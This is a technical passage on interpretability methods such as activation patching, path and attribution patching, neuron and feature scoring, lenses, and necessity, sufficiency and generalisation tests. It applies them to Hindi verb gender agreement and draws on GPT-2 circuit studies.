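When no alignable word is available, as often happens with Hindi tokenizers, a researcher could add random noise to the noun's embeddings. Zhang and Nanda accept this as a fallback but found that it can disrupt the mechanism under study. In GPT-2 small, the heads that copy the recipient's name gave it an average attention weight of 0.58 on clean prompts. When noise was added to the second occurrence of the other name, these heads split their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. Looking for a different pair of Hindi nouns is usually better.

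### Negative and misleading recovery

If a patch lowers *D* from −2.0 to −3.0, recovery is −0.2, because the activation from the महिला run has shifted the prediction further towards the masculine verb. A head that copies the noun's ending would have negative recovery here and positive recovery on लड़की and लड़का.

A head can also lower the score of the right answer. When Munigety patched heads in GPT-2 small, L9H9 had a recovery of +1.02, slightly more than the whole gap, while L10H7 had a strongly negative recovery. Wang and colleagues had already identified L10H7 as a head that lowers the score of the name it attends to. They speculate that such heads limit how confident the model is when it makes a mistake.

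Probability is a poor metric for finding negative heads. In Zhang and Nanda's corrupted runs, the original answer had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. Probability therefore missed one of the two known negative heads, L11H10, which the logit difference detected. The same would happen in the माली run if the model already gave ी almost no probability.

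Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the logit difference can mislead, because a patch that simply damages the model tends to lower the score of the answer the model previously favoured. In the gender example, damage that left the model with no preference would bring *D* from −2.0 to 0, which would count as a recovery of 0.4. The researcher should therefore check the scores of ी and ा separately, since a patch that carries feminine gender should raise the score of ी, whereas damage may only lower the score of ा.

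### Why the two patching directions disagree

Heimersheim and Nanda call patching from the clean run into the corrupted one "denoising", and the reverse "noising". Denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising whether it is necessary. Suppose that two heads bring the noun's gender to जात, where a neuron reads both and raises ी:

| How the neuron responds | Put one head's output from महिला into the माली run | Put one head's output from माली into the महिला run |
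|---|---|---|
| It needs both heads | no change | feminine verb lost |
| Either head is enough | feminine verb restored | no change |

The model uses both heads, but each looks irrelevant in one of the two tests. Patching the neuron has an effect in both directions because its activation already includes the heads' effects. A recovery near zero is therefore weak evidence that a head plays no part, especially because some models have backup heads that take over when others fail.

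Either prompt in a gender pair can serve as the clean one. Patching a feminine activation into the masculine run tests both whether that activation is sufficient for जाती and whether the masculine activation it replaced was necessary for जाता. Reporting the direction of the patch, feminine into masculine or the reverse, is clearer than relying on the words "clean" and "corrupted".

### Path patching

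When a patch at the noun changes the verb, the effect may have passed through many later components. Path patching tests a single connection. Suppose that head A works at the end of the noun and head B reads from there at जात. In the version that Wang and colleagues developed, the researcher would:

1. Run both prompts and store all activations.
2. Run the महिला prompt again with every head frozen at its stored value, except A, which gets its value from the माली run. The feed-forward layers recompute as usual. Save the input that B's value computation would now receive.
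3. Run the महिला prompt once more, replace only that input to B, let everything afterwards recompute, and record *D*.

Step 2 freezes the other heads, so any change in *D* comes from A's effect on B, either directly or through the feed-forward layers between them. The procedure takes four runs per pair of prompts. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has about 508,000 pairs of an earlier and a later head, and the later head can receive the signal through its query, key or value. Testing every combination is impractical, so researchers usually work backwards from the output.

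#### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues used path patching to find the circuit that became the model for later work. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads. The 26 heads in the circuit have these roles in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to":

| Heads | Number | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | at "went", record that the token before was "John" |
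| Duplicate token heads | 3 | at the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | 4 | at the second "John", attend to "went" and signal the same repetition |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | at "to", read this signal and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 3 | at "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | lower the score of the name they attend to |
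| Backup name mover heads | 8 | copy the name when the name movers are ablated |

The researchers first measured each head's direct effect on the output by replacing its direct contribution with the one from a sentence that had three unrelated names. Replacing L9H6, L9H9 or L10H0 greatly reduced the logit difference. These heads gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59. To test whether they copy names in general, the researchers calculated what each head would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens in over 95 percent of cases, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

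The researchers then looked for heads that affect the name movers' queries, and found the four S-inhibition heads. They found the duplicate token and induction heads by patching into the values of the S-inhibition heads, and the previous token heads by patching into the keys of the induction heads. At each step they examined where the new heads attended and tested what information they carried. The S-inhibition heads, for instance, carry both the identity of the repeated name and its position. When the researchers varied the two separately, position had more than twice the effect of identity.

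The circuit kept 87 percent of the model's logit difference when all other heads were mean-ablated. But the feed-forward layers were left intact, and removing every feed-forward layer after the first made the task impossible. The circuit therefore explains how information moves between words but leaves much of the processing at each word unexplained.

The same backward search could test whether one head handles both subject and object agreement in Hindi. A head that carries gender to the verb must receive the gender through its value, while its query and key determine which noun it reads. If one head handles both kinds of agreement, replacing महिला with माली should act mainly through the value, and adding ने should act mainly through the query or key. This is a hypothesis, and a model could equally use separate heads for the two constructions.

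### Attribution patching

Attribution patching replaces the many patched runs with an estimate. Let *a* be a component's activation in the माली run and *a* + δ its activation in the महिला run. The true effect of the patch and its estimate are

$$\Delta = D(a+\delta) - D(a), \qquad \hat{\Delta} = \nabla_a D \cdot \delta$$

The gradient is the rate at which *D* changes with each element of *a*. One backward pass, the procedure used to compute gradients during training, gives the gradient for every head and neuron at once. This pass and one run of each prompt are enough to rank the 352,256 neurons of Llama-7B.

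The estimate assumes that *D* changes at a constant rate from *a* to *a* + δ. This assumption fails badly for attention. In an invented example, a head divides its attention between two nouns, giving the object a weight of 0.99, and a patch to its query lowers the object's attention score by 6. The softmax then reduces the weight to about 0.20, a change of −0.79. But the softmax is nearly flat at 0.99, so the gradient gives an estimated change of only −0.06. A researcher who relied on the estimate could miss the head that switches between subject and object when ने appears.

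*AtP* (2024) identifies this saturation as one of two causes of false negatives and corrects for it by computing the exact softmax for patches to queries or keys. The other cause is that positive and negative effects can cancel in the gradient. The estimates can also be too large. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), estimated effects for connections between components were on average about twice as large as the true effects, with an *R*² of only 0.27 between the two.

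Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to nonlinear steps later in the network, so examining the patched neuron alone does not reveal it. They propose a reliability score,

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^{\top} H \delta|}{2\,|\hat{\Delta}|}$$

where *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of *D*. The numerator measures how fast the gradient itself changes along the patch. If the score is far below 1, the estimate is usually accurate, and near 1 the error may be as large as the estimate. Computing it costs about three times as much as a backward pass. Adding half of δ<sup>⊤</sup>*H*δ to the estimate corrects most of the error for small patches, and a version that divides the patch into five steps reduced the error by up to 82 percent in Llama-3.1-8B.

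Exact patches of a few components may be enough to correct a ranking. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) reports that, in GPT-2, four components accounted for 80 percent of the error. For the Hindi pair, a sensible procedure is to rank all components by gradient, patch the highest-ranked ones exactly, and patch the rest in random groups. *AtP* uses such groups to put a statistical limit on the effects the ranking missed.

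### Scoring single neurons

Many recent models, including Llama, have gated feed-forward layers, which calculate a neuron's activation as a product of two numbers. For an input vector *x*, neuron *k* has the activation

$$a_k = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_k \cdot x)\,(w_k \cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

and adds *a*<sub>k</sub>*d*<sub>k</sub> to the residual stream, where *d*<sub>k</sub> is its fixed output vector. The first factor is the gate. It is close to zero when *g*<sub>k</sub>·*x* is strongly negative. The second factor can be positive or negative, so the same neuron can push *D* in either direction.

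The neuron's direct share in *D* is *a*<sub>k</sub>(*u*<sub>f</sub> − *u*<sub>m</sub>)·*d*<sub>k</sub>. Suppose the dot product is 0.05 and the activation is 8 after महिला and −4 after माली. The shares are then +0.4 and −0.2, so the neuron adds 0.6 to the gap. A researcher who recorded only the size of the activation would see activity after both nouns but miss the change of sign.

Yu and Ananiadou scored neurons by how much each raised the log-probability of the answer, though their formula leaves out the gate. For the prompt "3+5=", the top-scoring neuron was in layer 28, and its output vector promoted "8", "eight" and the word for eight in other languages. When they ablated L17H22, the neuron's activation fell from 6.21 to 0.95. Comparing neurons before and after ablating a head can therefore link the head to the neurons it affects. For the gender pair, this would mean ablating a candidate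 head at जात and checking which neurons' activations no longer differ between महिला and माली.

Scores of this kind leave out a neuron's effects on later layers. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, include these effects using RelP, a method that modifies the gradient. RelP treats the attention weights, the normalization factors and the sigmoid part of the SiLU as constants during the backward pass. It also halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, because the ordinary gradient assigns the product's full value to each factor and so counts it twice.

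Researchers tested the procedure on English subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, with sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars have". About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb when mean ablation removed the other neurons' information. This count includes the same neuron twice if it appears at two token positions. Researchers can apply the same procedure to Hindi gender, since the model also supports Hindi, but the figure of 200 is only for English number agreement.

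A neuron with a high score may not respond only to gender, since many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents many more properties than a layer has neurons by using overlapping combinations of neurons. This is possible because few of these properties occur in any one text.

### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder offers a different unit. It is a small network that a researcher trains on a model's stored activations. It turns an activation vector *x* into a much longer list of numbers *f* and then rebuilds *x* from that list:

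$$f = \phi\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here φ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction with few nonzero entries in *f*. Each entry is a feature, with a fixed direction in *W*<sub>dec</sub>, and ideally it represents one property, such as a feminine subject. Researchers can patch or ablate features as they do neurons.

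Munigety's results show that selective features can be misleading. He trained an autoencoder on GPT-2 small and found features that were far more active when a particular name was the right answer. Ablating one reduced the logit difference by 0.7, but when he ablated fifteen such features together, the model still chose the right name on 98 percent of prompts. Those features explained only 31 percent of the variance in the activations, compared with 99.7 percent for the full autoencoder. More selective features tended to have smaller effects (*r* = −0.56).

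Researchers disagree about whether features are better units of analysis than neurons. Arora and colleagues found neuron circuits about as small as feature circuits for English agreement, and using neurons avoids the reconstruction error that an autoencoder adds. For Hindi, that error needs checking first, because an autoencoder trained mostly on English text might reconstruct Hindi activations poorly, and the missing part could include the gender signal.

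### Adding a direction

Instead of copying one component's activation, a researcher can add a chosen vector to the residual stream, which is often called steering. For gender, the simplest choice is the difference between the average stream after feminine nouns and the average after masculine nouns at layer *l*:

$$v = \bar h^{\,l}_{\text{fem}} - \bar h^{\,l}_{\text{masc}}, \qquad h^l \leftarrow h^l + \alpha v$$

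Setting α = 1 moves a masculine prompt by the average distance between the two groups. If *D* then changes from −2.0 to a positive value, the direction is enough to turn जाता into जाती. The test requires one run for each noun in the averages and one for each combination of layer, strength and test prompt.

If the direction *v* were computed from pairs like लड़की and लड़का, it would include the difference between the endings ी and ा as well as gender. Using equal numbers of nouns like महिला, लड़की, माली and लड़का largely cancels the endings, because each ending appears equally often in both genders. The researcher should then test the direction on nouns that were not in the averages, such as औरत and घर, and check that the auxiliary है does not change to the plural हैं.

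A successful result shows that later layers can respond to the direction, but it does not identify the heads that normally write it. A large α may also push the residual stream to values that never occur on real text. Removing the direction from महिला prompts tests whether the model depends on it.

### What intermediate layers appear to predict

The logit lens shows how a prediction develops. It takes the residual stream after a middle layer and applies the model's final normalization and unembedding matrix, skipping the remaining layers. One run of the model gives a list of likely next tokens for every layer. For the gender pair, plotting *D* layer by layer would show where ी first scores higher than ा.

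Researchers who applied the lens to Llama-2, which Meta trained mostly on English, found that the middle layers often decoded to an English word before the word in the prompt's language appeared near the model's final layer. *Indic-TunedLens* (Panchal, Varshney and colleagues, 2026) describes a later study from 2025 that reached a similar conclusion about multilingual models but covered only European and East Asian languages. Some models also produce romanized words in their middle layers.

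The logit lens assumes that middle layers already use the same directions as the last one. A "tuned lens" drops this assumption by learning a translation for each layer. Panchal and colleagues trained one for Indian languages on Sarvam-1, with text in ten of them, including Hindi, and in English. At layer *n* it computes

$$\tilde h_n = M_n h_n + b_n$$

and passes the result to the model's output layer. They chose the matrix *M*<sub>n</sub> and the vector *b*<sub>n</sub> to bring the resulting probabilities as close as possible to the model's own final probabilities. Each layer has one translation for all languages.

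They tested the new lens on multiple-choice questions, 235 of them in Hindi, and measured how often its top token matched the model's final prediction. With the logit lens, the match was below 2 percent for most Indian languages up to layer 15. With the new lens, it was 3 to 6 percent through most of the middle layers, so the lens still disagreed with the final prediction at more than 90 percent of positions there. The gain for Hindi was largest in layers 1 to 4, at 4 to 6 percentage points. The logit-lens figures fall sharply at the last layer, which is hard to explain because the lens and the model should give the same answer there.

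The most useful result for the debate about English may come from a single Hindi question about market monopolies. The middle layers seemed to favour English tokens when read with a standard tuned lens developed for English, but increasingly produced Hindi tokens when read with the Indian-language lens. Some of the English that a lens finds may therefore come from the lens itself. One question in one model is not enough to overturn the Llama-2 finding, especially since Sarvam-1 was trained on far more Hindi.

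Like a probe, a lens does not show which information the model uses, because the translation *M*<sub>n</sub> can rely on anything in the stream that correlates with the final output, including which tokens usually follow the current one. A lens can also miss information that later layers use if that information matches no token in the vocabulary.

Suppose, for example, that the lens decodes a middle layer after महिला as "goes". The English word has no gender, so it cannot explain why the model later chooses ी over ा. Either the same vector also encodes the feminine gender, or the model has not yet moved it from the noun. To find out which, the researcher could patch in the residual stream from the माली run at the same layer and position. If the verb changes to जाता, the vector already encoded the gender and later layers use it, even though the lens did not show it.

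## What evidence establishes a causal link

A head with a high recovery score is a candidate cause of a decision. To prove the link, a researcher needs a claim precise enough that an experiment could show it to be false. "These heads make the model choose the feminine verb form" doesn't specify which sentences it covers, what information the heads carry, or how much of the choice depends on them. A better claim for the pairs used so far would be that in habitual sentences without ने, these heads carry the subject's gender to the position before the verb ending, and at least a third of *S*, the gap in *D* between feminine and masculine prompts, depends on them.

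Writing down the claim and the results that would contradict it before the experiments keeps a researcher from adjusting the claim afterwards. For example, before testing his name features in GPT-2 small, Munigety listed three possible outcomes: removing them could break the prediction, weaken it or leave it unchanged.

The claim about Hindi verbs has to pass five tests, and a sceptic can still object after each one.

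| Test | What a pass looks like | What a sceptic can still object |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Removing the heads' gender information shrinks *S* far more than doing the same to comparable heads | The removal may have damaged the model in other ways |
| Sufficiency | Inserting their feminine activations into a masculine sentence moves the verb towards ी | The patch may work through a route that the model does not normally use |
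| Specificity | Other decisions in Hindi stay intact | The other decisions may be too easy to show damage |
| Traced path | The effect runs from the noun through the heads to the verb ending | Other paths may carry as much |
| Unseen sentences | The effect is about as large with new nouns and new sentence frames | The new sentences may share a shortcut with the old ones |

### Necessity and matched controls

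Almost any ablation does some damage, so a drop in performance needs a comparison. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, define necessity as

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{acc}(\text{control removed}) - \text{acc}(\text{circuit removed})}{\text{acc}(\text{intact model})}$$

The control is a random set of components from outside the circuit, with the same numbers of attention heads and feed-forward layers as the circuit. If a model scores 100 percent intact, 95 percent with the control removed, and 60 percent with the circuit removed, necessity is 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35.

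Control heads should come from the same layers as the heads being tested, because a head's influence on the output depends partly on its depth. In a layer of 32 heads, each head has only 31 possible controls. A head picked at random would have a larger effect than all the others one time in 32, or about 3 percent, so this comparison alone can't give very strong evidence.

The heads that ranked lowest in the search are a useful second control. Removing them should change almost nothing, so if the verb changes, the procedure probably has an error, such as a patch at the wrong token. They can't replace the random heads, because the researcher chose the lowest-ranked heads for their lack of effect.

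#### Backup heads

A necessary signal can look unnecessary when other components make up for its loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) shows how to calculate this compensation. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit difference but removing it lowers the difference by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3.

Wang and colleagues found eight backup heads in GPT-2 small and suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports the same kind of compensation in Chinchilla 7B, a DeepMind model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation. In Chinchilla, removing one attention layer increased the effect of another.

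The word "backup" suggests a head that switches on when another fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute this. They argue that the compensating components already oppose the main signal in the intact model, and that ablation only takes away what they were opposing. To test this, they moved a neuron's activation in steps between its value on a true statement and its value on a matching false one. With λ = 1 for the neuron's normal value and λ = −1 for its value on the other statement, a later component *r* should contribute

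$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

If a component switches on, its response would stay flat and then rise, whereas a component that always opposes the signal gives a straight line with a negative slope γ. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, 68 of the 81 later components that the signal could reach had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. In the indirect-object circuit of GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the method could reach fitted a line, and all seven slopes were negative.

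The four larger models did only one task, judging statements true or false, so the explanation may not hold for every backup head.

A researcher can look for backup heads by removing the candidate heads and searching again. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests how well this search recovers the known backup heads in GPT-2 small. The score is the probability that a known backup head ranks above another head, so guessing would score 0.5. Removing the correct primary heads first gave 0.94, while removing random heads with equal damage to the model gave 0.43. Removing four unrelated heads along with the correct ones lowered the score to 0.74. The search therefore needs a fairly accurate list of primary heads to start from.

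*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar check on circuits for animacy, the distinction between living and non-living things. The researchers deleted the circuit's connections and repeated the search in four models, but found no strong, compact replacement. They note that the search could have missed a backup spread over many more connections.

#### What zero ablation removes

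Setting a component to zero, called zero ablation, can remove much more than its gender information. Suppose a neuron's activation is 8 after महिला and 6 after माली, and each unit of activation adds 0.1 to *D*, the score of ी minus the score of ा. The neuron then adds 0.2 more to *D* after महिला than after माली. Zero ablation lowers *D* by 0.8 after महिला and 0.6 after माली, so it pushes both sentences towards the masculine. A researcher who tested only feminine sentences would overestimate the neuron's role in distinguishing gender by a factor of four.

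Ahmad and colleagues give a formula for this. If *m* is the midpoint of the two normal values and Δ is the other prompt's value minus this prompt's value, replacing the activation with *v* amounts to

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}$$

For the महिला prompt, *m* = 7 and Δ = −2, so zero ablation gives λ = −7. The normal masculine value is λ = −1, and without ablation λ never comes close to −7 on these sentences.

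Mean ablation with a gender-balanced average puts the activation near λ = 0, and *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) recommends either this method or substituting an activation from another prompt. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) also uses a constant, but finds it by optimization instead of averaging. None of these methods gives exactly λ = 0 for every pair. If the two nouns of a pair differ only slightly in activation, even a small distance from their midpoint gives a large λ, so checking λ for each pair is worthwhile.

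### Sufficiency and the dormant pathway

The sufficiency test inserts the heads' outputs from a feminine sentence into a masculine one. Donor prompts from unrelated sentences show what the inserted outputs carry:

- A different feminine noun should move the verb towards ी almost as much as the original one. If it doesn't, the heads may carry the identity of the noun.
- A different masculine noun should change very little. If it also moves the verb towards ी, the patch is disturbing the model in a way that has nothing to do with feminine gender.

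These controls work well for whole heads. Patching a single direction within a component has a further problem, which Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call an interpretability illusion. A patch along a direction *v* of length 1 changes the activation of the masculine run to

$$a_{\text{patched}} = a_{\text{masc}} + (v\cdot a_{\text{fem}} - v\cdot a_{\text{masc}})\,v$$

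The patch can flip the verb even if the component has no role in choosing it. This happens when *v* combines two unrelated directions:

$$v = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,(v_{\text{disconnected}} + v_{\text{dormant}})$$

The value along the disconnected direction differs between masculine and feminine nouns, but it doesn't affect anything later in the model. Changing the value along the dormant direction could change the verb, but that value is the same after both nouns.

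| Coordinate | Feminine run | Masculine run | Masculine run after the patch along *v* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnected | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Dormant | 1 | 1 | 3 |

In this hypothetical example, the patch raises the dormant coordinate to 3, a value it has in neither sentence, and this may make the model switch to the feminine verb. Patching the whole component would leave that coordinate at 1 and the verb unchanged.

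Makelov and colleagues found a real case of this illusion in GPT-2 small, where a single direction in a feed-forward layer seemed to encode the position of a name, although the layer contributes very little to the indirect-object circuit. They expect the illusion to be common in feed-forward layers because many directions there have no effect on the layer's output. Each of these layers in Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons but writes to a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, so at least 6,912 independent directions have no effect. A search that selects a direction only for flipping the verb can easily mix in some of them.

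A researcher can check a gender direction found like this by patching the whole component, or by removing the part of *v* that the layer's output matrix cancels and patching again. In the example, this removal would leave only the dormant direction, whose value is the same in both runs, so the effect would disappear. Makelov and colleagues consider directions in the residual stream less prone to the problem. Ahmad and colleagues note that the seriousness of the illusion is still disputed.

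A whole-component patch can miss a real gender direction if backup components or opposing signals in the same component cancel the direction's effect, so it is best to report the two kinds of patch together.

### Specificity: the verb ending or Hindi in general

A model may need a component to produce feminine verbs simply because it needs that component for everything. Li and Subramani tested for this in five models with six English tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions. For each task, they compared the effect of removing its own circuit with the effect of removing the other five tasks' circuits. When the circuits consisted of heads and whole feed-forward layers, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing the others with one search method, and 5.4 points more with another. When the circuits consisted of individual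 neurons, the differences were 29.4 and 26.8 points.

The overlap between circuits explains the difference. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components. Fourteen were entire feed-forward layers and three were attention heads, one of which attended mostly to the start-of-text marker. A claim about a few heads needs the same comparison, though it is not necessarily as weak as a claim about such a circuit.

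Neurons are more specific than heads and layers, but they vary more from prompt to prompt. With the first search method, only 3.9 percent of the neurons in a typical prompt's circuit also appeared in the circuits of at least half of the prompts, compared with 88.6 percent for heads and layers. A list of Hindi gender neurons from one sentence may therefore be accurate for that sentence but not for others.

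The comparison should include decisions that involve the same words but don't depend on the subject's gender. One is whether the auxiliary is singular or plural. लड़की जाती है ("the girl goes") and लड़कियाँ जाती हैं ("the girls go") have the same feminine participle, so their verbs differ only in है and हैं. Another is the choice between habitual and perfective verbs, which depends on ने. The researcher should also measure the model's average prediction loss on ordinary Hindi text. If all of these get worse, the ablation has damaged the model's Hindi in general, and the heads may encode something as broad as the language or the script.

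Such damage may not lower accuracy. If a model scores हैं 12 logits above the wrong form, that difference can fall by half and the model can still get every sentence right. The control decisions should therefore start with a logit difference similar to the one for gender, and the researcher should compare the proportion of that difference lost in each case.

If ablating the heads also disrupts agreement in some words other than the verb, that would broaden the claim without refuting it. In महिला अच्छी है ("the woman is good"), the adjective follows the noun and agrees with it in gender. If the ablation also reduces the model's preference for अच्छी over अच्छा, the heads probably carry gender information to any word that must agree with the noun.

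If removing some heads erases all information about the subject's gender, the model might default to the masculine जाता. Masculine sentences would then stay correct and only feminine ones would break, so the heads would appear to handle only feminine verbs even though they carry both genders. Patching in both directions can distinguish heads that carry both genders from heads for feminine verbs alone, because a head that carries both should also move a feminine sentence towards the masculine verb when it receives a masculine activation.

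### Tracing the path

Tests of necessity and sufficiency show that the heads matter but not how. For the claim about Hindi verbs, path patching should show gender information passing from the end of the noun, through the heads' values, to the score of the verb ending. Changing only the gender information that reaches those values should reproduce most of the effect of patching the heads themselves.

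A head could pass the other tests and fail this one. For instance, it might attend to जात and copy a gender signal that an earlier head had already brought there. It would still influence the verb, but the claim that it carries gender from the noun would be false.

Even a complete path may be one of several. The researcher can estimate how much the traced path leaves out by keeping it intact and averaging out the gender information in every other head. If *S* then falls from 5.0 to 2.0, the path accounts for 40 percent of *S* on its own. Ablating the path may give a different share, since the other paths may overlap with it or counteract it.

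### Success on unseen sentences

Researchers should choose attention heads on one set of sentences and test them on another. The top score in a search is partly luck, so that head's effect usually shrinks on new data. Li and Subramani used 1,000 prompts per task to find each circuit and 200 separate prompts to test it.

For Hindi, the examples used to find the attention heads and those used to test them must contain different nouns. If महिला ("woman") appears in both sets, even with different adverbs, the test can't show whether the heads respond to gender or to that word. The test examples should also use new sentence frames, because the heads might depend on a fixed distance between noun and verb.

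Rewording a prompt can affect heads and features differently. When Munigety reworded his English prompts, head L9H9 in GPT-2 small still had a recovery of +0.96, close to the original +1.02. The effects of his sparse autoencoder features weakened considerably, even though the features remained active on the same names. Establishing a feature's causal role in new Hindi sentences therefore requires repeating the intervention, not just checking that the feature still fires.

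#### How much circuits change between versions of a task

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, measured how much an English circuit depends on its prompts. They wrote 32 versions of four tasks, changing the sentence structure, the number of items or the kind of words. For each version, they found a circuit in up to three models, keeping the top 5 percent of connections. They used 600 prompts to find each circuit and 200 to test it.

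The Jaccard score measures the overlap between two circuits as the number of shared connections divided by the number in either circuit. Average overlap ranged from 0.30 to 0.66 across combinations of task, model and type of change. Two random sets of connections would score 0.026, and circuits from two halves of the same data scored 0.58. The circuits for some versions were therefore as similar as those from repeated searches on one version, while others were clearly different. The lowest average came from GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task when labels such as "Person X" replaced the names.

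The researchers also tested whether one version's circuit could reproduce the model's behaviour on another. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs of versions, in one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. They also asked Qwen2.5-7B which object was in a given box and found separate circuits for boxes at different places in a list. On questions about the eighth box, the circuit for that position reproduced 93 percent of the model's logit difference, measured from a baseline with no circuit, while the circuit for the first position reproduced only 27 percent.

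Overlap did not predict these results well. Its median was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for one-way pairs and 0.45 for pairs that failed both ways. Overlap also calls for caution because several different circuits can each validly explain the same behaviour (*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, 2026), and because it depends on the search method. Li and Subramani found an overlap of just 0.23 between circuits that two methods produced for the same task, but 0.56 between circuits that one of those methods produced for different tasks. Testing a circuit on new sentences is more informative than comparing lists of components.

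Mixing the versions in one dataset does not solve the problem, because the search can merge separate mechanisms into one circuit. Rai, Geva and Yao combined addition problems with the box questions and searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B. The combined circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes. However, the circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on the boxes, and the circuit for the boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. The combined circuit contained parts of both mechanisms, so its good scores were not evidence of a single mechanism. A search on a mixture of habitual sentences and sentences with ने could similarly produce one "Hindi agreement circuit" made of two unrelated parts. It is safer to search each construction separately and then test each circuit on the other construction.

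### Intervals and hundreds of heads

Every estimated effect needs a confidence interval. If a hundred sentences use only twelve pairs of nouns, they give information about only twelve pairs, so the interval should reflect variation between pairs. The usual method is the bootstrap, which draws twelve pairs at random with replacement, recalculates the effect from all their sentences, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95 percent of the results form the interval.

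Rai, Geva and Yao used the bootstrap to decide when a transfer had failed. They resampled each test set twice, compared the two scores and repeated this 2,000 times. They set the noise limit at the difference that 95 percent of the comparisons stayed below. The median limit was 5.6 percentage points, but it reached 21.9 for one version of the box task. A ten-point gap between two Hindi constructions could therefore be real or noise, depending on the sentences.

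Testing many heads creates false positives. With 1,024 heads and a threshold of *p* < 0.05, about 51 heads would pass even if none had any effect. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.00005 here. A less strict alternative limits the false discovery rate, the expected proportion of false positives among the heads that pass. Ahmad and colleagues set this limit at 5 percent.

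Using separate test data greatly reduces the multiple-comparisons problem. If the search selects one head and the researcher tests only that head on new nouns, the usual significance threshold of 0.05 applies. If the researcher tests ten heads, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.005 for each. The report should also count abandoned searches, such as those over other layers, token positions or scoring methods.

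### The formal circuit tests of 2024

Wang and colleagues had asked whether their circuit could do the task as well as the full model, whether it included every component involved and whether it contained any unnecessary ones. It failed the hardest of their tests. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned similar requirements into statistical tests:

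- **Equivalence:** on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to have the higher score.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the performance of the remaining model is unrelated to that of the full model.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection from the circuit matters more than removing a connection from a random path added to it.

Researchers applied the tests to six known circuits. The two that programmers had built into a model by hand passed every test. The other four had been found in trained models. Of these, the induction circuit passed the independence and minimality tests, and a circuit for completing code documentation passed the minimality test. The indirect-object circuit and a circuit for comparing years passed none. In two of the four, removing 20 percent of the connections made little difference.

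Passing these tests means that the data did not contradict the ideal. With 50 Hindi pairs, a poor circuit could pass because there was too little data to detect its faults, while with 50,000 a good circuit could fail over a trivial difference. Shi and colleagues also developed tests that a circuit passes only with evidence that it is more faithful than, say, 90 percent of random circuits. For a first Hindi study with few usable nouns, this comparison with random circuits is more useful.

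### An invented gender head

Suppose a search in a multilingual model with 32 heads per layer picks out head L18H7. The head and all the numbers in this example are invented. The search used twelve noun pairs such as लड़का and लड़की, whose endings match their genders. The researcher then tests the head on twelve new pairs of that kind and on eight pairs with misleading endings, such as हाथी ("elephant", masculine) and मैना ("myna", feminine). In the twelve new pairs with matching endings, *D* averages +3.0 after feminine nouns and −2.0 after masculine ones, so *S* is 5.0.

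| Test | Experiment | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Replace the head's output with its average over both genders | *S* falls to 3.2, a loss of 36% (interval 29 to 43%) |
| Matched control | Do the same to each of the other 31 heads in layer 18 | No loss above 4% |
| Lowest-ranked heads | Do the same to the 20 weakest heads from the search | No loss above 1% |
| Backup heads | Search again with L18H7 removed | The effect of L20H3 on *S* rises from 0.2 to 0.8 |
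| Sufficiency | Insert its feminine output into masculine sentences | *D* rises from −2.0 to +0.1, a recovery of 0.42 |
| Unrelated donors | Take the output from other sentences | Recovery is 0.40 with feminine donors and 0.01 with masculine ones |
| Traced path | Change only what the head receives from the noun | Recovery is 0.35 through the value and 0.02 through the query |
| New sentence frames | Repeat the sufficiency test with adverbs between noun and verb | Recovery is 0.37 |
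| Misleading endings | Repeat the sufficiency test with pairs like हाथी and मैना | Recovery is 0.38 |

A recovery of −0.38 on the nouns with misleading endings would have refuted the claim by showing that L18H7 is a copying head, and that the good results elsewhere in the table came from nouns whose endings happened to match.

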